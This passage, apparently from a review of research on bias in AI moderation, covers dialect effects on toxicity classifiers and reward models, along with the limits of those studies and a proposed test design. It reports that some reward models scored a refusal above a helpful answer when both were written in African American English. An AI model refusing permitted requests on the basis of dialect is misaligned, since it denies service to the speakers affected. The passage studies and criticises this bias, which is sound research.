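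All eight systems are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, and they don't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built to follow whole policies. A newer model might apply the exception better, but no model can recover an author's identity from a post that doesn't reveal it. IYKYK's annotators had the same problem. Chance and colleagues oppose solving it by having platforms predict users' identities, because that would increase surveillance of the same communities. The audit recommends sending such posts to human reviewers instead. That would reduce automatic blocking, but the low agreement among IYKYK's annotators suggests that reviewers would often disagree too.

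### Dialect

Evidence on African American English is more limited. In *Lost in Moderation*, dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of each service's false positives, but these figures don't give an error rate because the number of harmless dialect posts in the datasets is unknown.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier that was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments and does not take a policy as input. Ghimire used Blodgett's dialect model to select 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others. Their average identity-hate score was almost nine times as high, though both averages were below 0.05.

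The old bias probably persists in this classifier, but the test can't measure its size. The two sets contain tweets about different things, and the AAE set may include more swearing. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without anyone reading them, so the published false positive rates are really the shares of tweets flagged, whether or not they were harmful. As in the 2019 studies, a swear word may also have helped get a tweet classed as AAE. Ghimire's accompanying teaching tool includes matched sentences, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", but the benchmark didn't use them.

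In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used matched texts to test reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. It doesn't block anyone's posts, but it can influence what a chatbot refuses to answer.

The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software rules to translate all of them into AAE. They then checked how often 17 reward models scored the better answer higher. All 17 did so less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a model scored a helpful answer about where to have a sick dog put down above a refusal, but scored the refusal higher when the answers were in AAE.

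The models also generally gave lower scores to AAE answers, even when the prompt was in AAE. The software translations may be partly responsible. Speakers had rated one of the two translation tools' output as preserving the meaning well but only moderately natural (3.0 out of 5). When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models significantly preferred the standard version, nine preferred the AAE version, and two had no clear preference. These texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither result is conclusive.

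Neither dialect study tested a guard model that reads a written policy. Chance and Chang tested such models on reclaimed slurs, but not on the same messages in two dialects. These studies do not show whether a sentence such as "do not treat features of African American English as signs of harm" would reduce false positives or simply make a filter more lenient, as ShieldGemma's exception did for the n-word. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that similar guidance changed how people labelled tweets, but a guard model may not respond the same way.

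A useful test would give a guard model the same messages in both dialects, with and without such a sentence in its policy. AAE speakers would need to write the messages and judge which ones are harmful, because Mire's results changed so much when people did the translation instead of software. A comparison of two separate sets of harmless messages would need about 430 in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. That is far more than Halevy and colleagues' 17, though matched pairs could reduce the number. The test would also need harmful messages in both dialects, to check whether the added sentence leaves AAE speakers less protected from abuse.
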